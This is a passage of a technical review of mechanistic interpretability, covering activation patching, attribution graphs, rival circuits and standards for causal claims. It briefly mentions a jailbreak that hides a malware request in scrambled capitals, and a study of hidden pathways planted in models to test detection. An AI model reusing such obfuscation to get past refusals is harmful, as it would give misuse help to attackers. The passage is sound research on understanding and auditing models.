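Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, give a more general account of why a part of an activation can have a larger effect than the whole. Let Δ be the change in the activation between prompts, and w the gradient of the score. If we split Δ into a part along the learned direction and a perpendicular remainder, then to first order

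w · Δ = w · Δ_part + w · Δ_rest

The part has a larger effect than the whole exactly when the remainder moves the output in the opposite direction, as r does in the example. This can happen without a dormant direction, and it doesn't show that the part isolates the feature more cleanly.

The training objective can also favour such directions. On film reviews in the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B, a DAS direction in the final layer's output moved the answer three times as far as replacing the entire prompt did. The direction was trained with cross-entropy, which keeps rewarding larger changes. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained DAS to match the effect of replacing the prompt, most of the excess disappeared across fourteen models. Makelov and colleagues trained their directions to maximise the change in the logits, so the objective may also explain why their residual stream direction reached 140.7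 per cent while the whole stream reached 123.6.

### Patched activations outside the normal range

Neither prompt produces the patched activation (0, 1) in the example. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) calls any unit, direction or subcircuit a "hidden pathway" if it is inactive on normal inputs but affects behaviour under an intervention. An unusual activation may be harmless if the unusual part does not affect later layers, but it undermines a claim about the model's normal mechanism if it activates a hidden pathway.

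Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested whether researchers can detect interventions that work through normally silent pathways. They added hidden pathways that were silent on every test prompt to four language models with up to 7 billion parameters, then switched the pathways off to see which interventions depended on them. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", two standard measures that flag activations far from normal did worse than chance at detecting these interventions in all four models, because interventions that worked through a planted pathway tended to stay closer to normal activations than those that didn't.

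Liu and Chen got better results from a test further along in the network. They limited each later neuron to the range of values it takes in normal runs with the same answer, then measured how much of the model's preference for that answer disappeared. The test identified most successes that came through the wrong mechanism when individual neurons left their normal ranges. It was unreliable in the larger models when every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination of values was abnormal.

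Training a direction made the problem much worse. When Liu and Chen trained DAS on models with planted pathways that the neuron test could detect, 81 to 100 per cent of DAS's successes on the pronoun task depended mainly on those pathways. In GPT-2, penalising abnormal activity in later layers reduced that share to under 5 per cent.

In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8 per cent of successful interventions depended on neurons outside their normal ranges. In Qwen2.5-7B the figure reached about 30 per cent on a subject-verb agreement task, but only for a version of DAS that Liu and Chen had prevented from using the genuine direction. These results suggest that detectable hidden pathways are rare in ordinary patching of the residual stream. They don't settle the dispute about Makelov and colleagues' example, because it concerns the hidden neurons of an MLP. Disconnected directions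 are far more common there.

### Attribution graphs

Replacing parts of the model before drawing the graph can also make paths easier to interpret. In *Circuit Tracing*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replace the MLPs with a transcoder, a separate network that learns to reproduce the MLPs' outputs using units called features. Only a few features are active on any token, and many have a recognisable meaning, such as "the word Digital" or "say a sport".

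For each prompt, they add error terms that make up the difference between the transcoder's output and the real one. They also freeze the attention patterns and the quantities that normalisation divides by. The result, called a local replacement model, has exactly the same activations and output as the original on that prompt. The direct effect of a source feature s on a later feature t is now linear:

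A(s → t) = a_s · w(s → t)

where a_s is the activation of s, and w(s → t) is a sum over all the routes through attention heads and the residual stream that connect the two features. Each route's weight is the product of its steps. A step along the residual stream leaves the vector unchanged, while a step through a head multiplies it by the attention weight and by the matrices that produce the head's values and output. Adding up all the edges into a feature gives its input exactly. An active feature passes on this input unchanged, so we can also multiply weights along a chain of features, and the contributions of all chains add up to the logit, apart from constant terms.

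In the toy network, freezing makes the paths' contributions add up exactly to the output, but they don't predict the effect of an intervention. We can write f1(u) = u² as u × u and freeze one factor at its clean value of 3. The four paths then contribute 1, 2, 3 and 6, which add up to the output of 12. The path through both boxes contributes 6, but removing it from the real network lowers the output by 8, because the factor we froze also changes there.

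Attribution graphs can have millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues rank nodes by their total influence over all paths. They take the absolute value of each edge and scale the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. If A is the matrix of these scaled edges, then A² contains the sums over all two-edge paths, A³ over all three-edge paths, and so on. The total is

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

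where I is the identity matrix. Keeping only the most influential nodes typically makes a graph about ten times smaller while losing 20 per cent of the behaviour explained. Taking absolute values means that paths which cancel still count. If a node receives +3, −3 and +1, the first two edges each get 3/7 of the influence, although together they contribute nothing. B therefore helps researchers decide where to look, but it does not measure a path's net effect.

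The paths also depend on the kind of transcoder. Ameisen and colleagues compared a cross-layer transcoder, whose features write to all later layers, with a set of separate transcoders, one for each layer. On a prompt about capital cities, the average path had 2.3 edges with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with the separate ones. On "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the separate transcoders gave a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer transcoder reduced to features in layer 1. The shorter path is easier to read, but Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that it may leave out steps the original model takes.

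Later studies have kept the frozen setup. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies it to a model that processes images and text, and *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) uses it to trace how concepts form across layers. *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026) states that its edge formula ignores the nonlinearity of normalisation.

### What the frozen graph leaves out

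Error terms have no incoming edges, so a path that reaches one stops there. In one example from Ameisen and colleagues, a user hides a request for malware behind scrambled capital letters and the model refuses. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words are error terms, so the graph cannot show what triggered the refusal.

Freezing attention removes another part of the explanation. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes that the direct effects are exact but leave out how features influence attention patterns. When Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the graph shows an edge from "Sally" to the answer but not why the model attended to "Sally", which is the main step in induction.

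Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, restore some of this information. An attention score is a product of the residual stream at two positions, so they write it as a sum over pairs of features, one from each position:

score = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ aⱼ (vᵢᵀ W vⱼ) + bias and error terms

where a is a feature's activation, v its direction, and W combines the head's query and key matrices. In the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the relevant heads match features for names of aunts and uncles. When Kamath and colleagues removed these features from the keys of a selected set of heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead.

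With the other heads' attention patterns frozen, they got this effect by changing fewer than half as many heads as they needed when those patterns could adjust. They suspect that other heads compensate. A frozen graph would miss this compensation and make the chosen heads look more necessary than they are.

The new graphs still don't directly explain how positions compete in the softmax, and their edges are no longer exactly linear. The number of routes through attention heads grows exponentially with the number of layers between two features, so Kamath and colleagues place features at every layer. Each edge then crosses only one layer, which lets them calculate each head's share, but it also passes through the original MLPs, which are nonlinear.

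Finally, an attribution graph describes the replacement model, which may not work the same way as the original. Ameisen and colleagues checked this by changing features in the original model. Over 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature. For broader changes, the two models responded similarly one layer later, but the differences grew substantially over further layers.

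The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because the experiments also froze attention. As the paper points out, the experiments were nearly certain to confirm direct edges, so the real test is whether the effects continue along the rest of a path. Longer paths therefore need to be tested separately, preferably with attention and normalisation recomputed.

### Skill paths

In *Skill Path*, Chen and colleagues split the MLP's output by path without freezing anything. They write

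MLP(attn(X) + X) = MLP(attn(X)) + MLP(X) + compensation

where X is the input to the layer and attn(X) is the attention layer's output. The compensation term is whatever makes the equation true. In the toy network, f1's output of 9 becomes 4 from f0's output, 1 from the direct input and 4 in compensation. The compensation is the cross term that made the separate path effects fail to add up.

We now have four answers for the same path in the same network:

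| Treatment of f1 | Effect of removing input → f0 → f1 → output |
|---|---|
| Recompute f1 | −8 |
| Freeze one factor of f1 | −6 |
| Split f1 and hold the compensation constant | −4 |
| Draw f1 as a function of the input alone | No such path |

In GPT-2 small, Chen and colleagues divide each layer into 29 parts. Twelve of these apply the MLP to the output of one head by itself. Normalisation then rescales each head's output separately, so a head that writes a very small vector can look as large as one that writes a big vector. The MLP also receives inputs it would never receive in normal use. Compensation terms correct for this, so the decomposition is exact for the layer's output, but the skill paths exclude those terms and therefore leave out the interactions.

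The method also scores paths by how often they occur, so a high-scoring path could still have a small effect on the output. It finds circuits for many prompts that require a skill, such as induction, and looks for paths that appear in these circuits but not in the circuits for two altered prompts. One altered prompt keeps the background text but does not require the skill, and the other contains only the last token.

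Chen and colleagues tested the results by removing all the paths for a skill, between 325 and 622 of them. The model then failed to produce its original answer on almost all of the 500 samples for that skill, whereas removing 500 random paths did much less damage. This is good evidence that the selected paths matter as a group, but paths that recur across many circuits are likely to matter more than random ones anyway. Removing hundreds of paths together also does not measure the effect of any single path.

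## Which rival explanations fit the same patching results?

Patching a component shows what happens under one intervention. A claim about a mechanism also predicts the results of interventions that nobody has run. Suppose patching a head raises the logit difference by 0.5. A researcher describing a whole circuit may want to assume that the head would still add 0.5 after an earlier head had changed. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) show in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* that patching one component at a time generally cannot test this assumption, because different mechanisms can give the same results.

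### Why single patches visit only two lines

Let head A feed a later head B, and summarise each head's output by one number, a for A and b for B. Suppose b normally depends on a through the straight line b = ma + c. If we patch A, B recomputes, so the pair (a, b) stays on that line. If we patch B, A keeps its clean value a₀, so the pair stays on the vertical line a = a₀. Patching either head alone therefore only produces pairs on these two lines, whatever replacement values we use.

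Now consider the expression

g = (a − a₀)(b − ma − c)

The first factor is zero on the vertical line and the second is zero on the sloping one. We can therefore add any multiple of g to a formula for the model's output without changing its predictions for these experiments. For example, let b = a and a₀ = 0, so that g = a(b − a), and compare two formulas for the output:

| Experiment | a | b | a + b | a + b + a(b − a) |
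|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean run | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Patch A, let B recompute | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Patch B | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Patch A, hold B at its clean value | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Patch both | 1 | 3 | 4 | 6 |

Only the last two experiments can distinguish the formulas. When A is clean, moving B from 0 to 3 adds 3 under either formula. When A is 1, the same move adds 3 under the first formula and 6 under the second.

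Kadu and colleagues call the internal states that a set of experiments produces its reachable states. The blind space contains every difference between two hypotheses that is zero at all the reachable states. The reachable states and the blind space don't depend on the model's output, so a researcher can work out which hypotheses an experiment could separate before scoring the experiment. A hypothesis here is a formula for the output in terms of a and b, so no choice of states will separate two algorithms that lead to the same formula.

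### How many cubic formulas stay hidden

If any formula is allowed, a finite number of experiments rules out very little, because two functions can agree at every tested state and differ at any other. Kadu and colleagues therefore consider only polynomials up to a chosen degree, mostly cubics.

A cubic in a and b has ten coefficients, one each for 1, a, b, a², ab, b², a³, a²b, ab² and b³. Along a straight line, it becomes a cubic in one variable, which has four. Our two lines therefore give eight coefficients, but only seven are independent because the lines cross at the clean state and must agree there. The remaining three of the ten dimensions form the blind space, which is spanned by g, a·g and b·g.

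The same count works for more heads. Each head adds a line, and all the lines meet at the clean state.

| Heads | Coefficients in a cubic | Determined by single patches | Left undetermined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 7 | 3 (30.0%) |
| 3 | 20 | 10 | 10 (50.0%) |
| 4 | 35 | 13 | 22 (62.9%) |
| 5 | 56 | 16 | 40 (71.4%) |

Patching the heads jointly, using every combination of four values per head, determines all the coefficients. This takes 16 combinations for two heads and 1,024 for five. The percentages count possible terms in a formula, and a real network may not use any of the hidden terms, so the percentages aren't the probability that a researcher has the wrong mechanism.

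Researchers can also clamp B, which means holding it at its clean output b₀ while patching A. The states then lie on the horizontal line b = b₀ instead of the sloping one, and the simplest hidden term becomes (a − a₀)(b − b₀). Clamping determines as many coefficients as letting B recompute, but different ones. Doing both reduces the blind space for cubics from three dimensions to one.

### Affine, normalised and softmax connections

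A term as simple as g can go undetected because the connection from A to B is affine, meaning that b is a multiple of a plus a constant. For other connections, b follows a curve, and a polynomial goes undetected only if it is zero along the whole curve and along a = a₀.

In a simplified normalisation, b = β + ωa/√(κa² + ε), where the Greek letters are constants. Squaring to remove the root gives

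(b − β)²(κa² + ε) = ω²a²

which has degree 4 because of the term κa²b². The factor (a − a₀) adds one more, so the simplest hidden polynomial has degree 5 and no cubic can hide. A softmax contains an exponential, and no polynomial except zero stays at zero along such a curve. Single patches can therefore rule out every incorrect polynomial for a softmax connection, and the same goes for a sigmoid gate.

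This result rules out fewer rival explanations than it seems to. If e(a) is the value that B recomputes to, then (a − a₀)(b − e(a)) is zero on all the single-patch states for any kind of connection. With a softmax, the theorem excludes this expression only because it isn't a polynomial. The theorem also assumes that we tested every value along a continuous stretch of the curve. With a finite number of tests, some polynomial of high enough degree always fits. A short stretch of a softmax curve can also be nearly straight, in which case g is almost zero there and the evidence against g is weak.

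### How weak the evidence is in real models

Kadu and colleagues measured this weakness in 185 runs across five tasks on GPT-2 small, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B. In each run, they used the outputs of two attention layers and summarised each output by how far it pointed towards one answer over another. They took the replacement outputs from 32 other prompts and scaled the change by factors from −0.5 to 1.5.

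A cubic term always had some effect on the single-patch results, because the recorded states scattered around the fitted line. But g was usually much smaller on the single-patch states than on states from joint patching. Its mean square was more than ten times larger under joint patching in 171 of the 185 runs. In 180 runs, joint patching had a greater advantage over single patching for g than for 95 per cent of randomly chosen cubic terms.

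These figures describe which interactions an experiment could detect but don't show that the models contain any. The researchers chose the analysis after inspecting the data. The runs also overlap heavily, since they cover only 38 combinations of model, task and prompt. In 28 of those, every run passed the tenfold mark.

The comparison also depends on giving both designs the same range. When only the single patches extrapolated beyond real activations, joint patching appeared worse at detecting some term in 105 of the 185 runs. With matched ranges, it appeared worse in 9.

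### Does a Name Mover's effect carry over?

To find out whether B's effect changes when A does, we can run the missing experiments. Let Y(u, v) be the output when A has the replacement value u and B has the replacement value v, and write 0 for a clean output. The transport test measures

T = Y(u, v) − Y(u, 0) − Y(0, v) + Y(0, 0)

which is zero if B's effect carries over exactly. It resembles the interaction formula for two components, except that in Y(u, 0) we hold B at its clean output instead of letting it respond to A. For the two formulas in the table, T is 4 − 1 − 3 + 0 = 0 and 6 − 0 − 3 + 0 = 3.

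Kadu and colleagues applied this test to the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small, with each of the four S-Inhibition heads as A and each of the three Name Movers as B. In the median run, the root mean square of T was 0.007 logits, or 2.62 per cent of the Name Mover's typical effect. But the largest T within a run was typically 17.4 per cent of that effect, and the largest in any run was about 0.30 logits.

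The small result doesn't confirm the main claim about this connection, that the S-Inhibition heads steer the Name Movers' attention. The test holds the Name Movers' outputs fixed, which blocks that route, and measures only whether later layers combine the two heads' outputs additively. At most two full layers come after a Name Mover, which leaves little computation in which the outputs could interact. The result is also compatible with the interaction of −2.281 that Vaidyanathan and colleagues found for Name Mover 9.9, because they changed everything around the head, not just one earlier head.

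A preregistered replication used 24 new prompts from eight sentence templates. In every template, the median size of T was below both limits the researchers had set in advance, 0.10 logits and 1 per cent of the range of the Name Mover's effect. The second limit is more informative, but it is looser than it sounds because the range included extrapolated patches and, in the first set of runs, was about 6.5 times the typical effect.

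In the replication, Kadu and colleagues also tested four early heads with no known role in IOI, to see whether the S-Inhibition heads interact with the Name Movers more than other heads do. T exceeded ten times the numerical noise in all 281 usable runs with S-Inhibition heads, but in only 111 of 268 with the control heads. The plan required at least 90 per cent in both groups, so they make no claim about the difference and treat the transport result as exploratory. Even a clear difference would have been hard to interpret, because the control heads are in layers 0 to 3 and the S-Inhibition heads are in layers 7 and 8.

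Fitting a model to the single patches could not replace the extra measurements. A cubic formula fitted this way predicted T with a median error of 7.45 logits, while always predicting zero gave an error of 0.010.

### Counting every circuit in a small network

A formula describes how components combine, whereas a circuit lists the components or edges that produce a behavior. Kadu and colleagues expected circuits found with one kind of patching to fail under another, but their preregistered test did not show this. They point out that a set of components doesn't specify how those components combine, so it can't capture ambiguity about that. Circuits are ambiguous in a different way, because several sets can produce the same behavior.

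Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks small enough that they could check every possible circuit. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They ran each subnetwork with the rest of the network removed and found 85 that always gave the right answer. They then looked for ways to label the neurons in each of these circuits as logic gates that fitted their activations, and found about 536 per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

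Different labels can describe different algorithms. For instance, we can compute XOR as "either input, but not both" or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two algorithms and looking for neurons that matched their intermediate steps under patching. Both matched perfectly, and there were 159 ways to place them in the network.

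As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training the same network on several logic gates reduced the number, at least up to four gates. This fits the researchers' expectation that a network trained on more tasks would use its neurons more efficiently.

The counts are high partly because the test is easy to pass. XOR has only four possible inputs, and a circuit has to match only the final answers. Circuits that differ by a single edge also count separately. Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, so the problem isn't limited to logic gates. But those layers had only three neurons each, and none of the networks was a transformer.

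### Circuits with few edges in common

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for rival circuits in GPT-2 small. They searched for a small set of edges that could still do a task when every other edge carried zero, and then searched again with a penalty for reusing edges. For IOI, this produced two circuits:

| | Circuit A | Circuit B |
|---|---|---|
| Edges | 1,158 | 1,289 |
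| Accuracy of the circuit by itself | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy of the model without the circuit's edges | 46.2% | 45.8% |

Of the 2,351 edges in either circuit, only 96 (4.1 per cent) are in both. The overlap was between 4 and 11 per cent on every task tested. The circuits have a much larger share of their components in common (64.2 per cent for IOI), so they differ mainly in how those components are connected. A list of important heads would therefore change less between the circuits than a claim about paths would.

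Chen and colleagues conclude that each circuit can support the task independently. However, when circuit A is removed, the model does no better than guessing, even though 1,193 of circuit B's 1,289 edges remain. Either both circuits need some of the 96 edges they share, or the rest of the model interferes with B when A is missing. In both cases, B can't serve as a backup for A.

A larger search gives some support to the first possibility. Twenty circuits shared only 11 of the 7,382 edges that appeared in at least one of them. Chen and colleagues consider this evidence against a common core, but they also report that those 11 edges alone reached over 90 per cent accuracy. Measures of overlap weight every edge equally, so hundreds of edges that contribute little can make two circuits look very different.

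Three of the 11 edges alone reached 86.7 per cent accuracy. They form one path, from the input through the first MLP to the value input of head 10.7, then to the output. The three-edge circuit gives this head, a Negative Name Mover, no information for its queries or keys, so the head presumably attends to every position equally and lowers the repeated name's score more because that name appears twice. If so, the circuit gets the right answer by counting names, which differs from the method Wang and colleagues found in the full model.

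Removing any one of the three edges from the full model left its accuracy at 99.8 per cent or higher, so testing edges one at a time would have missed all three. Removing any two lowered accuracy to about 31 per cent. When the researchers prohibited all three edges, they could not find a circuit that scored above 80 per cent on IOI, though they did find good circuits when they handled the two possible orders of the names separately. No edge is therefore essential to every version of the task. But the usual IOI task mixes the two orders, and all the good circuits they found for it needed at least part of this core.

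Overlaps were similarly low in Pythia-160M, though its IOI circuits were only about 80 per cent accurate. Neither model is large, so we don't know how far the results extend to current language models.

### What the existence theorem assumes

Chen and colleagues also prove a theorem about why rival circuits should exist. They assume that each edge adds a fixed amount to the model's scores on each prompt, so a circuit's effect is the sum of its edges' effects. Each sum is then rounded to the nearest multiple of a small number δ. If there are more circuits of a given size than possible rounded results, at least two circuits must have nearly the same effect. If there are enough circuits, some such pair must also share few edges.

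The proof relies on strong assumptions. It leaves out normalisation and treats the edges' effects as additive, apart from a small error. Additivity is doubtful for a circuit that removes 96 per cent of the edges, because joint effects in GPT-2 small can differ greatly from the sum of separate effects. The counting argument also shows only that two circuits agree with each other, as two equally bad circuits would. The proof concludes that both match the full model by assuming that cutting the model down to a circuit changes its scores too little to alter its answers.

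Each additional prompt also at least doubles the number of possible results in the proof's count. The proof gives each head or MLP one edge, so GPT-2 small has 156 edges and fewer than 2¹⁵⁶ circuits of any one size. The counting guarantee can therefore cover at most 155 prompts, even if we record only one number per prompt. The theorem shows one way rivals could arise, but the evidence that they do arise in language models comes from the experiments.

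### Different circuits for the same computation

Two circuits can have different edges and still describe the same mechanism. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, tested this with a copying task in which a model sees a sequence such as A B C D … A B C and has to continue with D. They chose tokens from four bands, based on how often each appeared in the training data, and added a mixed control group. They ran ACDC three times for each of the five groups in five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and obtained 75 circuits.

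Different bands produced different edges, and rarer tokens produced larger circuits, so the circuits looked specialised. But edges found with only one band also helped with the others. In every model except the smallest, the edges shared by most bands recovered at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance. The researchers could also swap internal activations between bands. They suggest that edges can often replace each other, and that which one ACDC keeps depends on small differences between prompts.

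Bayat Makou and colleagues checked that their tests could detect a real difference by training small transformers to follow one of two rules, copying from the prompt or answering from memory, depending on a cue. The tests detected different mechanisms in six models where ablations had confirmed that the rules used different components. The negative result for copying is therefore informative, although the tests could miss accuracy differences below about 0.013 to 0.026, depending on the model. The tests also didn't cover specialisation by token position or within components.

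The way researchers score a circuit can hide these distinctions. Many studies, including the original test of the IOI circuit, score whole components and keep all their outgoing edges, even those the search rejected. In the copying task, this raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected edges.

### Consistency and specificity

Li and Subramani asked whether a circuit is consistent, meaning that the same parts matter across examples of a task, and whether it is specific to that task. For each of 1,000 examples, they selected the 10 per cent of units with the highest importance scores. They defined the task's circuit as the units selected in at least half of the examples. They did this for whole components and for individual MLP neurons, using EAP-IG and relevance patching (RelP), which replaces the gradient with a different backward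 signal.

| | Components, EAP-IG | Components, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of an example's circuit that is also in the task's circuit (median) | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Extra accuracy lost by removing the task's own circuit instead of another task's (percentage points) | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |

Component circuits were consistent but hardly specific, and neuron circuits were the reverse. Preliminary results for the learned features of Gemma-2-2B resembled those for neurons. There were exceptions. For example, removing the neuron circuit for IOI did not change accuracy on IOI.

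Finding the same components consistently can make a circuit look more like a unique mechanism than it is. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components appeared in the circuits for all six tasks. Fourteen were MLPs and three were attention heads, one of which attended mostly to the token that marks the beginning of the text. Such components may recur because almost everything the model does depends on them.

The two methods also found different circuits. The EAP-IG and RelP component circuits for the same task had a similarity score of 0.23 (0 means no overlap and 1 means identical). EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks scored 0.56, so changing the method made more difference than changing the task. These models have roughly two to four billion parameters, many more than GPT-2 small. But Li and Subramani compared sets of units, not the connections between them, so their results don't show whether particular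 paths are consistent or specific.

### Can stricter tests narrow the choice?

Some rival explanations fit the results only because the test is lenient. When Chen and colleagues used Edge Pruning to find circuits that only had to give the right IOI answer, the least similar pair overlapped by 6.4 per cent. When they also required the circuits to match the model's probabilities for every possible next token, the lowest overlap rose to 34.0 per cent. They attribute the increase to edges that preserve the model's general output and have little to do with the task. Even so, the stricter requirement excludes circuits that get the right answer but change the model's other predictions.

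Patching the rest of the network can also help distinguish rival explanations. *Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, a blog post about a toy network, describes two such tests. In the completeness test, restoring clean values outside the circuit should not bring back the behaviour. In the independence test, corrupting everything outside the circuit should not destroy it. Several sets of nodes had passed the usual tests of sufficiency and necessity perfectly, but one set scored highest on both of the new tests. The researchers then compared the best circuits that shared those nodes but had different edges, and all of them tied.

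That tie matters for path claims because they are about edges. It may have arisen because the tests patched whole nodes. Edge interventions and path patching could separate some of the tied circuits, but not if the network really had two equivalent routes.

Choosing the smallest circuit doesn't solve the problem either. Méloux and colleagues found that sparsity did not single out one explanation in their networks, and they question whether one extra node is a good reason to reject a completely different account. They suggest requiring an explanation to cover all of the network's internal states and to give a causal reason for anything it leaves out. This standard is much stricter than matching the output, but they don't show that only one explanation would meet it.

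### Are prediction and control enough?

Another reply is that we don't need a unique explanation, only one that lets us predict or control the model. Méloux and colleagues note that classical mechanics has two formulations, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which describe the world differently but predict the same experimental results. Defenders of distributed alignment search made a similar argument in the dispute about dormant pathways.

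The reply works when the rival explanations predict the same results for the interventions someone plans to carry out. If Bayat Makou and colleagues are right, a developer who wants to know how Pythia copies rare tokens can use a circuit found with common ones. But the formulas a + b and a + b + a(b − a) give the same output only until someone changes both heads, when they predict 4 and 6. Circuits A and B in GPT-2 small give the same answers, but a developer would monitor different edges depending on which circuit they used.

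Control is also a demanding standard, because a developer usually wants to change one behaviour without affecting others. Component circuits that are not specific to one task would be poor targets for such an edit. Li and Subramani note that this concern applies less directly to safety methods that alter directions in activation space instead of whole components. A developer using those methods would still have to measure the side effects on other tasks.

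## How should claims about safety-relevant mechanisms be worded?

Researchers who write "these heads make the model refuse" may be claiming more than any patching experiment has shown, because other mechanisms may fit the same results. Four papers from 2026 propose ways to state exactly what has been established. The proposals cover different stages of a study, from defining the question to recording the patched activations, so a researcher can use them together.

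### Estimands, interventions and the explanations left over

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, ask authors to state their estimand, the interventions that the claim covers, and the explanations that the evidence cannot tell apart. They use Pearl's division of causal questions into associations, interventions and counterfactuals, and apply it to refusal:

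| Question | What a positive result supports | What it doesn't support |
|---|---|---|
| Do activations at this layer predict refusal? | Refusal can be decoded from the layer | The layer computes refusal |
| Does changing the activations change how often the model refuses? | The change has this effect under the tested conditions | This is the only refusal mechanism, or the effect carries over to new kinds of prompt |
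| Would a certain change have made the model refuse this prompt? | It would have done so on this prompt | The same change would work on other prompts |

Joshi and colleagues describe counterfactual claims, the last row, as largely unverifiable. This is too pessimistic for patching, because we can rerun the network on the same prompt with one activation changed. But a rerun doesn't establish what the activation represents. A direction that changes refusal might represent harmfulness, or some feature of wording that correlates with harmfulness in the test prompts. A rerun also doesn't rule out that another route would have produced the same refusal. Authors mention these remaining explanations least often.

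In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of 186 claims from 50 papers with the methods behind them. About half of the claims could be read as stronger than the evidence, though that share depends on how they ranked common verbs. For example, they counted "encodes" as a possible counterfactual claim, and did the same with "the circuit" where "a circuit" would do. They acknowledge that such words may only be convention in the field, so the figure measures how often readers could be misled. It doesn't mean that half of the findings are wrong.

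### Two audits of stated assumptions

*Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (Lin and Liu, 2026) objects to reporting a score, such as how much of a behaviour a circuit preserves, as if it established that the model works as the circuit describes. That conclusion also requires assumptions, such as that the circuit includes every relevant route and that patching does not activate a dormant one. A patch can have a large effect even if these assumptions are false.

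They propose that authors should:

1. say in the abstract whether the claim is causal or only an association;
2. name the strategy that is supposed to identify the cause;
3. list the assumptions in a numbered section, with the evidence for each;
4. give a test for each core assumption, an analysis of what happens if it fails, or a finding that would count against it;
5. explain how the conclusions would change if the main assumptions were false.

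Lin and Liu checked how far current practice is from this in ten well-known papers on circuits, probes, causal abstraction and sparse autoencoders (networks that split activations into simpler features). One person coded all ten. None had a section on identification assumptions, though six discussed some assumptions. In the coder's judgment, none had a test that could falsify the causal claim. Five used a validation score as causal support without separating the two, and three did so in part.

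Some of Lin and Liu's coding is harsh. They code the IOI paper as having no such test, although Wang and colleagues devised a completeness test and reported the groups of heads on which their circuit failed it. Lin and Liu also write that the IOI paper never addressed the problem of parallel routes, but the Backup Name Movers it describes are a parallel route.

In the second audit, two people independently coded 30 papers, and neither found a section on assumptions in any of them. Under a strict rule, 19 papers used a validation score in place of an identification argument, and under a lenient one, 26 did. This was least common in papers on activation patching (two of seven) and most common in those on sparse autoencoders and causal abstraction (all nine). Lin and Liu suggest that work on patching illusions has made researchers who study activation patching more careful.

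However, the coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details. An abstract rarely shows whether the main text has a section on assumptions, so finding none in 30 abstracts adds little to the first audit, which searched the main texts. The coders also agreed only weakly about whether a paper disclosed its assumptions, with a kappa of 0.26 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The audits are reasonable evidence that explicit lists of assumptions are rare in this field. It is much less certain how many papers overclaim, and Lin and Liu say their samples cannot establish this.

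### Confidence in a stated average

Even a well-defined effect is usually an average over a sample of prompts, and many papers report it without a margin of error. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, treats the average as the estimand. The author of a claim declares a distribution D of inputs, a distribution Π of interventions, and a score Y between 0 and 1. The quantity to estimate is

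θ = E[Y(X, I)], with X drawn from D and I drawn from Π

If the researcher fixes the number of tests n in advance, the sample average is within √(log(2/δ) / 2n) of θ with probability at least 1 − δ. A margin of 0.05 at 95 per cent confidence requires 738 tests. But researchers often check the results as they come in and stop when they seem good enough, which invalidates this guarantee. Asiaee therefore uses confidence sequences, intervals that stay valid however often someone checks them. A version that adapts to the variance of the scores needed 10 to 30 times fewer tests in the experiments. The method also lets researchers concentrate on suspected failures, provided they reweight the results to match Π.

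Asiaee applied this to denoising in the IOI task, with circuits of 3 to 13 heads. Each circuit's score was the share of the clean logit difference restored by setting its heads to their clean outputs. Average scores ranged from 0.959 to 0.972. With the adaptive method, it took 110 tests to certify that the three-head circuit recovers at least 90 per cent of the difference, and 102 tests for the 13-head circuit.

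So a few Name Movers pass almost as easily as a circuit four times the size. The certificate is correct, but it uses a measure on which late heads score well with little help from the heads that detect the repeated name. Scores are also capped at 1, which hides any overshoot. A narrow confidence interval can't make up for a measure that fails to distinguish the rival explanations, and Asiaee states that the method addresses estimation, not identification.

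Another experiment shows why a claim should state the distribution of interventions. Asiaee simplified a network that classifies handwritten digits in several ways, then swapped internal units between images to test whether the simplified and original networks still agreed. When each unit had a 10 per cent chance of being swapped, the best simplification agreed with the original 99.0 per cent of the time. When the chance was 50 per cent, the figure fell to 68.9 per cent, and no simplification came near 90 per cent. The statement "this simplification is 99 per cent faithful" is therefore incomplete without the swap rate.

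### A template for path claims

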